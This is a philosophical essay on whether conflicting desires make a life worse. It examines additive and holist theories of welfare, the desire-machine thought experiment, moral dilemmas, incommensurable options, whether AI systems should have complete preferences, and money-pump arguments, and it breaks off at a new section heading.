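Raibley's *Welfare over Time and the Case for Holism* (2012) argues that additive theories rate lives full of incoherent plans and rapidly changing projects too highly. Suppose one woman becomes a partner in a law firm, quits to open a bakery, sells it as soon as it makes a profit, trains as a pilot, and gives up flying once she has her licence. Another spends the same years building a legal aid practice, where each success makes the next one possible. If they satisfy equally many desires of equal strength, an additive theory assigns both lives the same total welfare. A holist can say that the second life went better. Antti Kauppinen, whose view Raibley describes, thinks that achievements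 are worth more when they build on one another and less when they are unrelated.

Atomists have a good reply to this example. Dale Dorsey counts long projects as goods in their own right, on top of the smaller successes within them. The second woman then has an extra achievement, the practice itself, so the two totals were never equal. Other atomists, including Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, suspect that people who favour lives like hers mistake a better story for a better life. In any case, the first woman's aims didn't conflict. She wanted different things at different times and got them all, so even if her life went worse, that wouldn't show that conflict is bad.

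Raibley also holds that someone who realises conflicting values benefits less than she would from realising the same values without the conflict. His reason is that an adult's well-being depends largely on how well she functions as a rational agent, and functioning well requires consistent values, both at a time and over time. On this view, conflict is bad for an agent in something like the way illness is bad for an animal.

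In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) distinguishes values from mere desires. You value something if you have a stable, informed attachment to it, identify with that attachment, and treat it as justifying what you do. Identifying with an attachment typically involves not being conflicted about it. A sudden wish to knock down an icicle is only a desire, and satisfying it does you much less good than realising something you value.

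In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), Valerie Tiberius also bases well-being on values. She thinks our lives go well to the extent that we fulfil values that suit us emotionally, that we endorse on reflection, and that we can fulfil together over time. The lawyer might come to think of success at work as doing a few cases well, which would leave her evenings free and make her better company at home, so her values would support one another. But much of the benefit is that she can fulfil more of what she values, and an atomist would recommend the change for the same reason. To show that mutual support is good in itself, we would need a case in which it didn't lead to more fulfilment.

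Harry Frankfurt's ideal was wholeheartedness. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he describes a wholehearted person as fully resolved about where she stands. She may still have conflicting desires, like a recovering addict who has sided against her craving. Frankfurt worries about people who are divided about what they care about, because whatever they do, they act against part of their own will. He allowed that ambivalence could sometimes be reasonable, but thought that nobody could want it for its own sake. Even if he was right, it doesn't follow that ambivalence is bad in itself, because things that nobody wants for their own sake, such as queues, can be neutral in themselves.

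Both philosophers' views have precedents in Plato. In the *Republic*, Socrates divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite. He tells the story of Leontius, who longs to look at some corpses, is disgusted with himself, and finally runs up to them cursing his own eyes. Socrates says that in a just person each part does its own work under the rule of reason, so that he becomes one man instead of many, and he compares this order to bodily health. In the *Gorgias*, by contrast, Callicles says that to live well we should let our desires grow as large as possible and satisfy them all.

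Plato gives less support than he may seem to for the view that conflict is bad in itself. He thinks reason should rule because it knows what is good for the whole soul. He admires agreement on the right aims under that rule, so desires that merely happened to agree would not be enough. The most wretched man in the *Republic* is the tyrant, even though his life revolves around one dominant passion.

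### Is Ben worse off than Ana?

The example gives Ben the same moods as Ana, but this is hard to keep in mind, and people tend to picture him lying awake at night. If being torn did upset him, the additive theory could count that too. His wish to be free of the distress would be another frustrated desire, and his total would fall below 0.

In *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, Kelley (2024) uses a similar thought against the additive theory's treatment of frustration. He argues that, by desire theorists' own standards, it is implausible that something could be bad for you if it didn't bother you at all. If that is right, it is hard to see how a conflict that doesn't bother Ben could be bad for him. A holist might answer that a spouse's secret affair harms you even if you never find out. But in that case you have lost a faithful spouse, which is something you care about.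 Ben has lost something too, but the additive theory has already subtracted 5 from his total for that loss.

Another test of the verdict is to make Ana's aims conflict but keep the results the same. Suppose her publisher is solvent but only publishes local authors, so she has to give up the novel if she moves to the coast. Her aims now conflict because of circumstance, but she still gets the move and not the novel, and she feels the same about it. She doesn't seem worse off than when the publisher went bankrupt. If she were, her well-being would depend on what the publisher would have done if she had stayed.

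So the holist should probably say that only some conflicts are bad in themselves, perhaps those where the agent wants both a thing and its opposite. But Marino argued that these are no worse for an agent than conflicts due to circumstance. If she is right, and the publisher's rule doesn't make Ana worse off, then Ben's conflict doesn't add to his loss either. The holist has to explain why it matters that Ben was bound to miss out on something he wanted, when he was also bound to get something he wanted.

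#### What counts as bad for Ben

The comparison also depends on whether a frustrated desire is bad in itself. Shelly Kagan suggests that failing to get what you want may only be the absence of a good, just as a lack of pleasure is not pain. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, replies that it seems worse to want sunshine on a cloudy day than not to care about the weather. But he thinks this is probably because people who want sunshine are usually also averse to cloud, and he tentatively concludes that the basic bad is getting what you are averse to.

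He distinguishes desire from aversion with the example of a train traveller who hears a rumour of free beer. She would love one, but she isn't at all disappointed when the rumour turns out to be false. She desires the beer but isn't averse to going without it.

Suppose that Ana feels this way about her novel, while Ben is averse to moving, with strength 5, as well as attracted to it. Their totals now depend on what counts as bad:

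| What counts as bad | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not getting what you want | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Getting what you are averse to | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Both | 0 | −5 | +5 |

In the last two rows Ben is worse off than Ana, as the holist says, but the totals are still simple sums. He is behind in the second row because he got something he dislikes and she didn't. If we feel that Ben is worse off, we may be responding to his dislike of the move and not to the conflict. We can check this by giving Ana an equally strong aversion to remaining unpublished. Both of them then total 0 in the second row and −5 in the third.

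The third row also shows how easy it is to count one loss twice. Heathwood objects to views that count both frustration and aversion, because someone who is averse to a thing usually also wants it not to happen. On such views, Ben loses 5 for a frustrated desire and another 5 for an aversion, though he has only one disappointment about moving. A penalty for conflict is open to the same objection. If the conflict is bad because it guarantees that Ben will be frustrated, and he has already lost 5 for that frustration, the holist counts the same loss again.

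Many real conflicts look worse than the additive theory implies, and atomists can explain this too. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) describes a smoker who spends a month resisting constant cravings. If his resolve has strength 6 and his craving strength 4, he scores a net +2 throughout on the additive theory, although he would call the month terrible. Heathwood explains the difference by counting only desires for things a person finds genuinely appealing, and leaving out those that merely dispose him to act. The smoker's resolve is of the second kind, so the month comes out at −4. This seems right, and it doesn't require conflict to be bad in itself.

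#### Two ways to penalise conflict

The holist might still want to say that Ben's life is the worse one. The philosopher A. C. Ewing, whom Raibley quotes, pointed out that relations among the parts of a whole can change the value of the parts, or can add further value or disvalue to the whole.

If conflict changes the value of the parts, we might say that it halves the value of getting what you want. Ben then gains 2.5 from the move. But he is also conflicted about staying, so it seems that missing out on that should take away only 2.5, and his total is still 0. To put him below Ana, we would have to halve his gain and leave his loss at 5, for a total of −2.5. It is hard to see why being conflicted about something should make getting it less good without also making missing out on it less bad.

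The other option is to leave the gain and the loss alone and subtract a further amount, $c$, for the conflict:

$$W_{\text{Ben}} = 5 - 5 - c$$

This gives the verdict the holist wants, but only because we put $c$ there. Raibley's account of agency offers a reason for including it, since an agent with inconsistent values may be functioning badly even if nothing else goes wrong. That reason is stronger in some cases than in others. If Ben has built his life around two values that undermine each other, so that he works for a cause on weekdays and against it on weekends, he is plausibly failing as an agent. If he merely feels drawn to both the coast and his old street, considers both, and decides, he seems to function as well as Ana does.

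I don't think the comparison shows that conflict between desires makes a life worse in itself. Ben's distress, his aversions and his frustrated desire explain nearly all of the difference. The question is more open for deep divisions in what a person values, but even there it is hard to imagine someone whose agency has broken down but who has lost nothing else as a result.

### The desire machine

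If conflict among aims is bad in itself, removing it by any means should do a person some good. A thought experiment in Paul Forrester's *The Desire Machine* (2024) can test this. A machine performs minor neurosurgery on you that makes you want everything that actually happens, and you then return to the real world. Because you no longer want anything to be different, you lose any motivation to act and slide into what Forrester calls a pitiable lethargy.

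He designed the case as a counterpart to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people the simulated experience of whatever they want. Many people think it would be bad for them to plug into Nozick's machine, which is a problem for hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good in itself. A desire theorist can explain what is wrong with plugging in, because the people inside don't really get what they want. That explanation doesn't apply to Forrester's machine, where people do get what they want.

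The additive theory therefore implies that Ana and Ben should both use the machine. Ben comes out wanting to live on the coast and no longer wanting to stay where he was, so his total rises from 0 to +5 or more. Ana comes out wanting to live on the coast and to leave her novel unpublished. If both desires have strength 5, her total is +10, the same as if she had kept her old desires and published the book.

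Holism about conflict makes the problem worse. People who want everything that actually happens, and nothing else, have no conflicting desires, because everything that actually happens can happen together. If harmony is good in itself, it makes their lives better still, beyond the good of having their desires satisfied. Raibley can avoid this result, because someone who no longer does anything is hardly functioning well as an agent. But then his objection to the machine is that it destroys agency, and the harmony it produces does not count in its favour.

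Raibley gives two further reasons why a theory based on values does better here than one based on desires. Values are harder to alter than desires, so there is no easy shortcut to well-being. And a person benefits from a value only if she helps to realise it through her own activity, which the machine's users don't do. The first reason is only practical, since we can imagine a more powerful machine that rewrites values too. The second rules out lethargic lives, but we could set the machine to give people a sincere, lifelong devotion to some trivial task that they are certain to complete, such as sorting their own buttons. They would be active and wholehearted, and their values would never conflict, but most of us would still not want to be made like that.

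### Deleting one aim

A more limited machine could remove conflict by deleting just one desire. If it deletes Ben's desire to stay, he becomes like Carla and his total rises from 0 to +5. But if it deletes his desire to move, and he moves anyway, his total falls to −5. His desires are equally coherent in both cases. So even on the additive theory, he benefits from losing the desire he was going to frustrate, not from coherence as such. Deleting Ana's desire to publish a novel would help her just as much, although that desire doesn't conflict with anything.

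Whether deleting a desire seems to really benefit someone depends on what she loses. An addict who wakes up without her craving is surely better off. But suppose the machine cures the lawyer's conflict by deleting her wish to spend time with her daughter. She makes partner, works until nine, and feels no regret. On the additive theory, her life improves from 0 to +5, and a holist who wanted to reward harmony would add more. Yet it is natural to think that something terrible has happened to her. Even leaving aside her daughter's loss, the lawyer no longer cares about one of the best things in her life.

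Opinions will differ about less dramatic cases. People often give up on things they can't have, and many are better off for it. Ana might stop wanting to be a novelist after a few years and take up painting. She would have one fewer frustrated desire, and she might have more time for things she can do well. But giving up the ambition would bring the same benefits even if it had never conflicted with her other aims.

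Some of this may be a worry about the method rather than the result. A person who gives up an aim after thinking about it has used her judgement, whereas the machine bypasses it. If that is the worry, we might look for rules about how desires should change, and use them to distinguish the changes that come with growing up from those made by neurosurgery.

### Norms of coherent desire change

Forrester objects to judging a change in desires by the desires a person has beforehand, because almost every change would then count as bad. If you want coffee tomorrow, losing that desire makes you less likely to drink coffee tomorrow, which is a loss by your present desires. By the same reasoning, we should never have given up our childhood desires.

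Suppose instead that we judge a change by the desires a person has afterwards. If you could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking, the desire to take up woodworking seems better because you are more likely to satisfy it. But if easily satisfied desires are better, then desires that are already satisfied are better still, which leads us back to the machine.

Forrester next considers rules of coherence. For example, a person should not want both P and not-P, or want something she knows to be impossible, and she should want the means to her ends. Her desires should change in ways that bring the whole set closer to reflective equilibrium, a state in which they fit together without tension. A desire theorist can then say that she shouldn't enter the machine, because the desires it would give her are not a coherent extension of the ones she has now.

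One of Forrester's three objections is that observation keeps supplying new information as we make our beliefs more coherent, but it isn't clear what would do this for desires. Dorsey suggests that people's judgements about the lives they have lived could do it. Forrester replies that each of us has only one life to judge, and that someone who had lived in the machine would judge that life very favourably. This seems too hasty as an objection to coherence in general, since we also learn from shorter experiences. Someone who always wanted to go skydiving may try it once and find that she hates it. But it is a fair point about the machine, whose users like everything they experience.

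Judging changes in a person's desires by coherence also gives the wrong answers. An adult's desires are not a more coherent version of the ones she had at five, yet there was nothing wrong with acquiring them. A person with no desires at all is coherent, but would be better off with some. And Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires, but that didn't make it a good desire to have.

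The remaining objection matters most for whether conflict makes a life worse. Even if entering the machine would break these rules, it doesn't follow that life inside it is any worse. The rules apply to changing from one set of desires to another, and someone who had been in the machine since birth would never have made that change. The additive theory would still imply that her life was excellent.

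The rules may not even prevent the step. Suppose that every month for thirty years, the machine removes a desire that you know you can't satisfy or that conflicts with another. Each change is small and makes your desires more coherent, so each one follows the rules. By the end you might have very few desires left, all of them satisfied. As with the lawyer's preference cycle, the rules don't determine which of her aims she should keep.

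Forrester's own solution is to give up the idea that one desire is as good as another. He thinks that a desire represents its object as good, in roughly the way that a belief represents something as true, and that it is fitting to the extent that the object really is worth wanting for that person. The more fitting a desire is, the more she benefits when it is satisfied. If $w_i$ measures how fitting each satisfied desire is, her well-being is

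$$W = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

The machine makes people want every injustice that occurs, and these desires have low weights. Forrester concludes that the weighted total is lower inside the machine than outside.

This doesn't follow if all the weights are above zero. Someone who wants everything that happens has an enormous number of satisfied desires. A million of them with an average weight of 0.001 and a strength of 1 add up to 1,000, while an ordinary person with 200 perfectly fitting desires of the same strength gets 200. To avoid this, Forrester would have to say that satisfying some unfitting desires gives no benefit or is bad for you, or that many trivial benefits can't outweigh a few important ones.

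But he seems right about where to look for the problem. The lawyer is worse off without her wish to be with her daughter because it was worth having, whereas the addict's craving wasn't, so she is better off without it. We can say this while judging each desire separately. Forrester's formula is still a sum, with no term for how well a person's desires fit together. It also gives no reason to think Ben's conflict is bad in itself, since there may be strong reasons both to move to the coast and to stay.

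### Hedonism and objective lists

Other theories of well-being give conflict a smaller role. Hedonists think conflict matters only if it affects how much pleasure or pain people feel. They would judge Ana, Ben and Carla equally well off, since all three have the same moods. But hedonists may have to recommend the desire machine, because Forrester describes its users' experiences as uniformly positive.

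Objective-list theories say that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. If living on the coast brings Ana, Ben and Carla the same friendships, they benefit equally, despite Ben's wish to stay. The machine does badly on this theory, since people who never try to do anything won't achieve much. If the list included inner harmony, conflict would be bad in itself. But defenders of such a list would have to explain why harmony belongs on it, and to account for the lawyer who gains harmony by ceasing to care about her daughter.

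Some objective-list theorists also think variety is good in itself. Thomas Hurka, as Raibley reports, holds that a well-rounded life is better than a narrow one with the same amount of achievement. This is a form of holism, but it doesn't favour people whose aims never conflict. A man who wants to be a good doctor, cellist and father will find that his aims compete for his time far more often than those of a man who cares only about medicine. If Hurka is right, the first man may have the better life partly because he has aims that conflict.

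## Can it be right to keep conflicting aims?

A man who wants to be a good doctor, cellist and father could stop his aims from competing by giving up two of them. If all three are worth having, that seems a poor solution. Several philosophers have argued that many valuable things are incompatible with each other, and that someone who appreciates them will naturally have conflicting aims.

### What remains after a decision

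Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of this argument in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*, which compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. Suppose you believe that a shop closes at six and also that it stays open until eight. When you find out that it closes at six, you give up the other belief and have no reason to miss it, because it was false. But a lawyer who turns down a partnership to keep her evenings free hasn't discovered that the partnership wasn't worth wanting. Her desire for it may survive as regret about the cases she will never argue. Philosophers use the term "remainder" for what survives.

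Williams thought that obligations resemble desires in this respect. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at the gym, both at seven. If she goes to the airport, she still owed something to the friend at the gym.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams argued in a later paper that rationality requires us to see conflicts among beliefs as ultimately eliminable, but doesn't require us to see ethical conflicts that way. This may be because two incompatible things can both be worth wanting, whereas two incompatible beliefs can't both be true.

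Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus also used remainders to argue that some moral dilemmas are genuine, meaning that a person does wrong whatever she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains the argument with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who has no other consolation. He will appropriately feel guilty whichever he chooses, and guilt is appropriate only if he has done wrong, so he does wrong either way. Critics reply that this assumes he should feel guilt rather than regret. An army medic who has to amputate a leg without enough anaesthetic regrets the pain intensely, but doesn't think she acted wrongly.

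The lawyer's case needs only regret. But Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. The natural step is to distinguish outweighing a reason from cancelling it. If Mary's friend at the gym phones to release her from her promise, she no longer has that reason to go and has nothing to regret. If he doesn't phone, she still has the reason, even if her other promise matters more. But the feeling of regret doesn't establish which kind of case it is, since an addict may regret turning down a drug. We have to ask whether what Mary gave up was worth having.

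### Marcus on consistent principles

Marcus (1980) denied that a dilemma proves a person's principles inconsistent. On her definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there. Her example is a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules give different winners when a red ace meets a black two. They are still consistent, because the cards might fall so that no such pair ever comes up.

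By this definition, the lawyer's wish for partnership and free evenings is consistent, because some possible firm closes at five. Wanting to accept a promotion and also wanting not to accept it seems inconsistent, since nobody could do both in any world. Williams discussed a similar conflict, in which Agamemnon ought to kill his daughter, because a goddess is holding up his fleet until he does, and ought not to, because he is her father. Williams redescribed the two obligations as furthering the expedition and refraining from the killing, which Agamemnon could fulfil together if the goddess let the fleet sail. We can likewise redescribe the lawyer as wanting the work that comes with the promotion and not wanting the hours. Beirlaen thinks the redescription fails only when someone has no separate reasons behind the two demands, as when an authority orders people both to do something and not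 to do it.

The definition doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The encyclopedia gives the example of a defence attorney who must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. The two duties would never clash in a world without perjury, but that doesn't help her. Marcus argued that people should arrange their lives and institutions to have fewer such clashes. The attorney should keep both principles and try to change the circumstances.

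There is also a formal argument against dilemmas. Write $O(A)$ for "the agent ought to do A" and $C(A)$ for "the agent can do A". A dilemma then consists of three claims:

$$O(A), \qquad O(B), \qquad \neg C(A \wedge B)$$

Suppose Mary ought to meet each of two friends but can't meet both. These claims are consistent with one another, but they lead to a contradiction if we add two principles. The agglomeration principle says that anyone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both, and the second principle says that "ought" implies "can". Together they imply that Mary ought to meet both friends, and therefore that she can, which is false.

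Williams rejected agglomeration, the principle that if someone ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. He pointed out that an analogous principle plainly fails for desires, since Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Beirlaen replies that we need agglomeration for ordinary reasoning. If Smith ought either to fight in the army or to do alternative service, and ought not to fight, we combine the two obligations and conclude that he ought to do alternative service. Beirlaen would therefore allow agglomeration only where the agent can fulfil both obligations.

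The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another argument, which doesn't use agglomeration, as more powerful. If Mary ought to go to the gym, and going there means not going to the airport, then it seems she ought not to go to the airport. But she promised to go to the airport, so she both ought and ought not to go there.

This is a real difficulty for dilemmas of obligation, but much less of one for conflicting aims, because wanting something doesn't automatically make us want the consequences of getting it. The lawyer can want to be a partner, and know that partners miss their evenings at home, without wanting to miss them.

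### Plural values

In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that people have many ultimate ends, such as liberty and equality, and that these are not all compatible. He thought people would always have to sacrifice some ends for others, and that this doesn't show that someone has made a mistake. He distrusted the belief that all values can finally be reconciled, partly because people had used it to justify slaughter.

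Michael Stocker used regret to argue for plural values in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990). If all value were of one kind, someone who chose the larger amount would have nothing to regret, just as someone who takes twenty pounds instead of ten doesn't miss the ten. The lawyer may miss her evenings even if she was right to choose the partnership, because the partnership doesn't give her what the evenings did.

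Thomas Hurka replied that regret doesn't require different kinds of value. Someone who can save either five strangers or one should save the five, and may rightly regret the death of the one. Similarly, in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard forces Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and she has the same kind of reason to save each. Hurka's reply weakens Stocker's argument for pluralism but broadens the case for conflicting aims, since a person could be right to have them even if only one kind of thing mattered.

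### Defenders of ambivalence

Suppose the lawyer's father ignored her for most of her childhood, and is now old, affectionate and dependent on her. She loves him and resents him. Frankfurt, who thought people should be wholehearted in what they care about, would see this conflict as a defect in her will. But to become wholehearted, she would have to stop responding either to how he treated her or to how he is now.

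Logi Gunnarsson defends people like her in "In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation" (2014). He argues that being true to oneself sometimes requires deep ambivalence, so that a person who insisted on taking sides would misrepresent who she is. Amélie Rorty, in "The Ethics of Collaborative Ambivalence" (2014), adds that ambivalence can be constructive, because people who take both sides seriously may find a way to do justice to both, often with others' help. The lawyer might visit her father every week but refuse to pretend that he was a good parent.

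In *Ambivalence* (2017), Hili Razinsky questions the assumption that ambivalence divides a person. She argues that an ambivalent person holds two attitudes as opposed to each other, and that holding them this way connects them within a single point of view. If one person felt love and another felt resentment, for example, neither would be ambivalent.

Trying to be wholehearted can also do harm. David Velleman discusses a patient of Freud's, known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Frankfurt would advise him to side with the love and disown the hatred. Velleman argues that the man had already tried this, and that disowning his hatred had made him ill.

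One objection to keeping conflicting aims is that ambivalence can stop a person from forming any intention. A couple who can't decide whether to have a child, for example, may put off the decision until they are too old. Frankfurt's worry about a divided will is most convincing in cases like this, which are close to the obstructive kind of ambivalence that Brunning thought especially harmful. The objection is weaker when a person decides and remains ambivalent, as the lawyer does when she visits her father. She needs a settled intention, but her desires don't have to agree with it.

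### Fitting aims in bad circumstances

Defenders of conflict between aims might mean that it is sometimes not bad, that it is good because it is a fitting response, or only that removing it would do more harm than leaving it. These claims need different support. Suppose two students face the same choice as Sartre's student, and both stay with their mothers. One is torn, and the other finds the choice easy because he never cared about the occupation. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, says that we would think something was wrong with a student who found the choice easy, and would be less willing to trust him with important decisions.

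This seems right, but the second student's fault is his indifference to the occupation, and he would have that fault even if his mother had died years ago. If the war ends, the first student will still love his mother and care about his country's freedom, but he will no longer be torn, and he will be no worse a person for it. So the conflict wasn't good in itself. Both of his aims were worth having, but his circumstances prevented him from fulfilling both.

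The arguments also don't prove that conflict isn't bad. Grief is a fitting response to a death, yet it is awful to suffer, and being torn between aims could be bad in the same way. But the arguments do undermine the step from "this conflict is bad" to "this person should get rid of one of her aims". A widow would lose more than she gained from a pill that ended her grief by making her stop caring about her husband. This applies only to aims worth having, which excludes the addict's craving.

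### Incommensurable options

The student may also be unable to rank his two options. Options are incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Philosophers detect this with the small improvement test. If a slight gain for one option, like the lawyer's extra thousand a year, doesn't settle the choice, the options are incommensurable.

The test applies to options, not to the values behind them. Preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake serve very different values, but the choice between them is easy. Wang explains the difference using a theory by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. On their theory, two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one, usually because a person can reasonably weigh the considerations in more than one way.

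For example, suppose the big firm scores 10 for work and 2 for home life, and the small firm scores 4 and 8. The lawyer may reasonably give work any weight $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to home life, so each job's total is

$$w \times \text{work} + (1 - w) \times \text{home}$$

The improved offer in the table adds half a point to the big firm's score for work.

| Weight on work | Big firm | Big firm, improved offer | Small firm |
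|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.6 |

The improved offer beats the original at every permissible weight, so she should prefer it. But neither version of the big firm's offer beats the small firm's at every weight, and neither loses at every weight, so she doesn't rank either version against the small firm's offer. If the big firm's score for work rose above 13, its offer would win even at a weight of 0.4, and she would rank it above the small firm's.

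This gives her incomplete preferences but can't give her a cycle. If every permissible weighting puts A above B and B above C, they all put A above C too. A cycle can arise only if she settles different comparisons in different ways. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare a conflicted person to a jury. Suppose three jurors rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the jury had to be unanimous, it would leave all three pairs unranked. The lawyer with cyclic preferences among three jobs likewise compared one pair by interest, another by pay and the third by evenings. If she had admitted that none of these was decisive, she would have had gaps in her preferences instead of a cycle.

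Some philosophers think such gaps reflect only ignorance, and that one of the student's options is better even though he can't tell which. Wang notes that this is a minority view, and that the choice would seem hard even if the student could predict exactly what would happen to his mother and how much he could contribute to the war. He would still have to decide how much each mattered.

### Should AI systems have complete preferences?

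*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses incommensurability to criticise a standard assumption in research on making AI systems act in line with human values. The assumption is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Such an agent needs a utility function, and therefore complete preferences.

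Human preferences are often incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. People evaluate their options by each value separately, then weigh the values against one another as far as they can, and then act on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps.

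Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rationality requires people to fill the gaps in their preferences. The main argument for this requirement is that gaps lead to bad trades. The lawyer might give up the big firm's improved offer for the small firm's, and then give that up for the big firm's original offer, which is worse than the one she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down.

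They adopt the view that preferences need only be coherently extendible, meaning that any gaps could be filled without creating incoherence. The lawyer's gap meets this standard because she could coherently come to prefer either firm, but her preference cycle does not, because adding further preferences would not remove it. The argument therefore supports incomplete preferences but not cyclic ones.

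Their other objections to expected utility are more practical. For many utility functions, no feasible computation can find choices that fully satisfy the theory. The theory also predicts little by itself because, as Isaacs noted, almost any behaviour fits some utility function.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons for building AI systems that lack a complete ranking, safety and faithfulness to the people the systems serve. An AI career adviser with a complete ranking of jobs might steer the lawyer towards partnership every time, although she has no preference yet. This is a good reason not to invent a ranking for her, but it doesn't show that the adviser's own preferences should be incomplete. The adviser could accurately represent her lack of a preference and consistently prefer to let her decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that globally coherent agents are not the only option,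 and they concede that it is unclear how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale.

#### Replies to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues

Wang objects that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat incommensurability as "bounded rationality", a result of people's limited ability to think things through. The objection seems unfair, since they discuss those limits separately and attribute gaps in preferences to plural values.

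Wang's objection to their positive proposal is stronger. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, instead of maximising preference satisfaction. Wang points out that the standards for a single role can also produce incommensurable options. The defence attorney's duties of confidentiality and candour both come from her role, so telling her to act as a good attorney would not resolve the conflict. *Positive Alignment* (2026) is more favourable to the proposal and cites their work to support letting such standards override preferences in some circumstances.

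Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving AI systems a separate score for each value. Wang argues that separate scores don't identify hard choices. A common method rules out an option only if another option scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. Given a choice between preventing a genocide and eating a cake, this method rules out neither, because the cake scores higher for taste. In effect, it allows any weighting of the values. The lawyer's example avoids this by limiting the weights to a reasonable range. Wang proposes something similar for AI systems, in which a system counts as preferring an option only if several scoring models with slightly different weights all rank that option higher. Wang has not tested this proposal, and someone would still have to decide which weights are reasonable.

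Training data create a further difficulty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally require people to choose between two answers and don't let them reply that the answers are incomparable. This can make a fully rational person seem to be making mistakes. When Wang chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, the choice might express an existing preference, an arbitrary pick, or a preference formed by deliberating about a hard choice. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases.

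Queloz (2025) raises a broader doubt about what language models can learn about values. Where truths fit together systematically, a model can infer some from others. Queloz argues that insofar as truths about values don't form a system, models can't do this, and people have to do more of their practical thinking for themselves. If Queloz is right, a model told how the lawyer had settled ten conflicts between work and home might still be unable to infer how she should settle the eleventh.

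## What does inconsistency cost the agent?

Conflicting aims may harm an agent even when it is right to keep them. Philosophers studying preference cycles have concentrated on the risk that someone else will exploit the agent. Psychologists studying conflicts among goals have looked for distress, and for plans that people think about but never act on.

### The money pump

Suppose the lawyer holds a contract with the big firm (A). She still prefers A to the small firm (B), B to the government office (C), and C to A. A recruiter offers to swap her contract for another for £1,000, and she cares enough about each difference to pay it.

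| What she does | Contract she holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---:|
| Starts | A | 0 |
| Swaps A for C | C | 1 |
| Swaps C for B | B | 2 |
| Swaps B for A | A | 3 |

After three moves, each to a job she prefers to the one she had, she is back in her first job and 3 poorer. Repeating the moves would cost her another 3. The recruiter doesn't need to charge for every swap, since one small fee on the last would leave her in job A with less money than she started with. He also doesn't need to lie to her or know anything she doesn't. If he did, her loss might only show that she was badly informed.

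Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, sets out the argument that philosophers build on such cases. Agents who act on disorderly preferences can foresee ending up with something clearly bad by their own standards. Rational agents don't do that, so they don't have disorderly preferences.

The example is a weak forecast of the lawyer's bank balance. Few people meet a recruiter with three contracts to hand and no limit on swaps, and after one round she would surely notice that she was back in her old job with less money. Her expected loss, which is her chance of meeting such a recruiter multiplied by what she would lose before noticing, is probably pennies. Defenders of the argument instead want it to show that her preferences lead her to a result she likes less than one she could have had for nothing. Most replies therefore try to show that someone can have cyclic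 preferences without ending up with such a result.

The example also assumes that she cares only about where she ends up. If she enjoys haggling and thinks 3 a fair price for an afternoon of it, the recruiter hasn't exploited her.

### Looking ahead

The obvious reply is that the lawyer should think ahead before she trades. Suppose she knows that the recruiter will make three offers, first C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She can reason backwards from the last one. If she held B, she would swap it for A, so accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A. She prefers C to A, so she will refuse the second offer. At the first offer, she is therefore choosing between keeping A and ending up with C. She pays 1, takes C and stops, with a job she prefers to her old one.

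In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson answers with a pump that works on people who look ahead. The recruiter now first offers to let her keep A if she pays 1. If she declines, he offers to exchange A for B at no charge. If she declines that too, he offers to exchange A for C, also at no charge. Accepting any offer ends the negotiations, and if she turns down all three, she keeps A and pays nothing.

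Again she reasons backwards. At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A at a price of 1 and B for free. A is worth over 1 more to her than B, so she pays 1 for a contract she already had.

Someone who never looked ahead would do better here. She would refuse to pay for her own contract, refuse B because she prefers A, and then accept C without paying anything. The two pumps work on different kinds of agent, and Thoma cites Gustafsson's book for the point that both kinds can get into trouble. So the lawyer can't protect herself simply by planning more or planning less.

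In Gustafsson's pump, she could keep A without paying by refusing all the recruiter's offers. But she would then have to turn down C at the end, when no further trick can follow and C is the job she prefers. And if she refused all trades everywhere to protect herself, she would miss many that would have done her good.

### Keeping to a plan

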